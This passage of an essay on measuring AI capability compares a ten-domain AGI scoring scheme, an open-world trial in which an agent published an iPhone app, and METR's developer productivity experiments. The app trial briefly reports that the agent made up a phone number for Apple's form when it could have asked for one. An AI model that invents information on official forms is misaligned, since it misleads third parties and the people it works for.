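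| Component | Roughly what it covers | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Facts about the world | 8 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 |
| Mathematics | Mathematical knowledge and skill | 4 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind while using it | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information | 0 |
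| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored information | 4 |
| Visual processing | Making sense of images | 0 |
| Auditory processing | Making sense of sounds | 0 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 |
| Total | | 27 |

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) gives GPT-5's total as 58. GPT-5 gained four points over an earlier model for visual processing and six for auditory processing, but none for memory retrieval or speed. Both models are now old, so their totals don't describe current systems.

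This scheme gives the most direct answer to the complaint that benchmark makers choose tasks without a theory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten domains are fixed in advance, so a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable few. But the paper also says that doing well in ten domains doesn't show that a system can cope with new conditions, and that people still have to decide how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

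Those decisions can change the result. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that the ten components exclude six physical or sensory domains of the human model, which covers abilities such as smell and touch. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) starts from the same human model but keeps only five domains and gives sensory and motor abilities half the total weight. A system that was perfect in the other four but had no sensory or motor ability would score 50% under that weighting, while *A Definition of AGI* would deduct nothing for its inability to move.

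A more basic objection is that a classification of human abilities may not fit machines. Factor analysis finds abilities by looking at how people differ, so it can't find one that practically everyone has, such as remembering where they put a password while they finish a job. A language model may lack such an ability. The divisions between human abilities may not apply to language models either, since Ilić and Gignac found no support for them in the models' scores. A few memory tests may therefore represent a model's memory much less well than a person's.

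Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that human abilities are the right list because they define AGI by comparison with an educated adult. This defends their definition well, but it doesn't show that a system scoring 90 points could do 90% of what an educated adult does at work.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* argues against adding up the points, because strength in one component can then hide a complete lack of another. A system with full marks in nine components and no ability to store new memories would score 90, even though it would forget each day's work. This is a reason not to treat a partial score as a measure of how close a system is to AGI, but it doesn't affect the definition of AGI, which requires all 100 points.

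The list of abilities may be more useful for explaining failures than for calculating a total score. Mazeika and colleagues, including Hendrycks, attribute many failures in the Remote Labor Index to weak audiovisual abilities, which left systems unable to check their own designs. GPT-5's score of four out of ten for visual processing fits this explanation, although the explanation comes from researchers who helped create both tests.

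### One app, examined closely

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis et al., 2026) proposes giving up large samples of tasks. In a typical open-world evaluation, an agent works on one or a few tasks that would take a person days or weeks, often among real users and services. People may step in when something unrelated to the tested ability blocks the agent. Researchers then study the record of what the agent did instead of reducing it to a score, as a benchmark would. In one example, Anthropic had Claude run a small office shop with real customers and money.

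Kapoor and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model can do. If a task is precise enough to score automatically, developers can train a model on similar tasks, which may raise its score more than its ability. But a capable agent may also fail because a website requires proof that the user is human, and people can't step in to help with such obstacles across hundreds of test runs.

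In their own first trial, the researchers had an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 develop a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. They were more interested in the paperwork, such as security certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms, than in the programming. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The trial cost about $1,000. Development and submission accounted for $25 of that, and most of the rest went on repeatedly checking whether Apple had replied.

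People intervened five times, four times because of Apple's rules or a software crash and once because the agent couldn't find login details it had already received. The agent also invented a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, and found a way to cut its running costs from $35 an hour to $3. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing. A benchmark that checked only whether Apple had published the app would not have recorded any of this.

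This realistic trial was run only once, so an agent with quite low reliability could still have succeeded. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models cleanly. Other researchers would also struggle to repeat them exactly, because websites change and later agents may find accounts of the trial online. Human help makes it harder to say how much the agent did by itself.

These trials avoid the "whole wide world" objection mainly because the researchers claim less. They chose the task themselves instead of drawing it from a list, which would be a serious fault in an estimate of general competence. It matters much less here, because one success is enough to show that an agent can get a simple app published with little help. Readers may still wrongly extend the result to app development in general, so Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to state which ability they are testing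 and what would follow from a success, record every intervention, and publish the logs.

### METR's trials with working developers

An AI system can do well on realistic tasks and still not save anyone time, because somebody has to check its work. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this for GDPval. If a professional tries the model once and redoes the task by hand when the result isn't good enough, the expected time is

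time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's time, R the time to review its work, w its win rate and H the time a person needs without AI. For the average task, H is 404 minutes and R is 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and had a win rate of 39%, which gives 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. GPT-5 worked 90 times as fast as a person, but the whole job would go only 12% faster. With GPT-4o, which won 12.5% of the time, it would take about 15% longer than working by hand.

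A field experiment can measure the effect instead of estimating it. Between February and June 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks they already planned to do in their own projects, then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%, according to METR's report on a follow-up (METR, 2026). Because the assignment was random, developers couldn't have saved AI for the harder tasks.

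This design handles the choice of tasks better than any of the benchmarks, since the tasks came from the developers' actual plans. But the result covers only experienced programmers, mostly working on projects they knew well, with the tools of early 2025. The study also measured how much AI helped people, not what AI could do alone.

METR began the follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones from a wider range of projects. It also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Across more than 800 tasks, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI (plausible range from 38% less to 9% more). The new developers took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

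METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

This kind of selection hides some of the benefit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six. AI then saves 20 of 100 hours, or 20%. If the developer leaves two of the four tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, it will show a saving of only 10 hours out of 80, or 12.5%.

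METR therefore thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data very weak evidence of how much larger. The conclusion seems reasonable, though it depends more on interviews and the likely direction of the bias than on the measurements, since both ranges are consistent with no effect. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), estimated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favour a large effect.

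Asking people directly gives much higher numbers. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR has reason to doubt this figure, because its earlier research found that developers misjudge how much AI helps them. METR's own staff, who knew of those findings, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work.

METR is considering several new experiment designs. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more developers to accept working without AI. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or nothing would reduce the incentive to hold back particular tasks, but even more developers might then refuse to take part. METR could also give everyone the same tasks, so that developers couldn't hold any back. It would then have to choose those tasks itself and show that they represent the work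 developers do.
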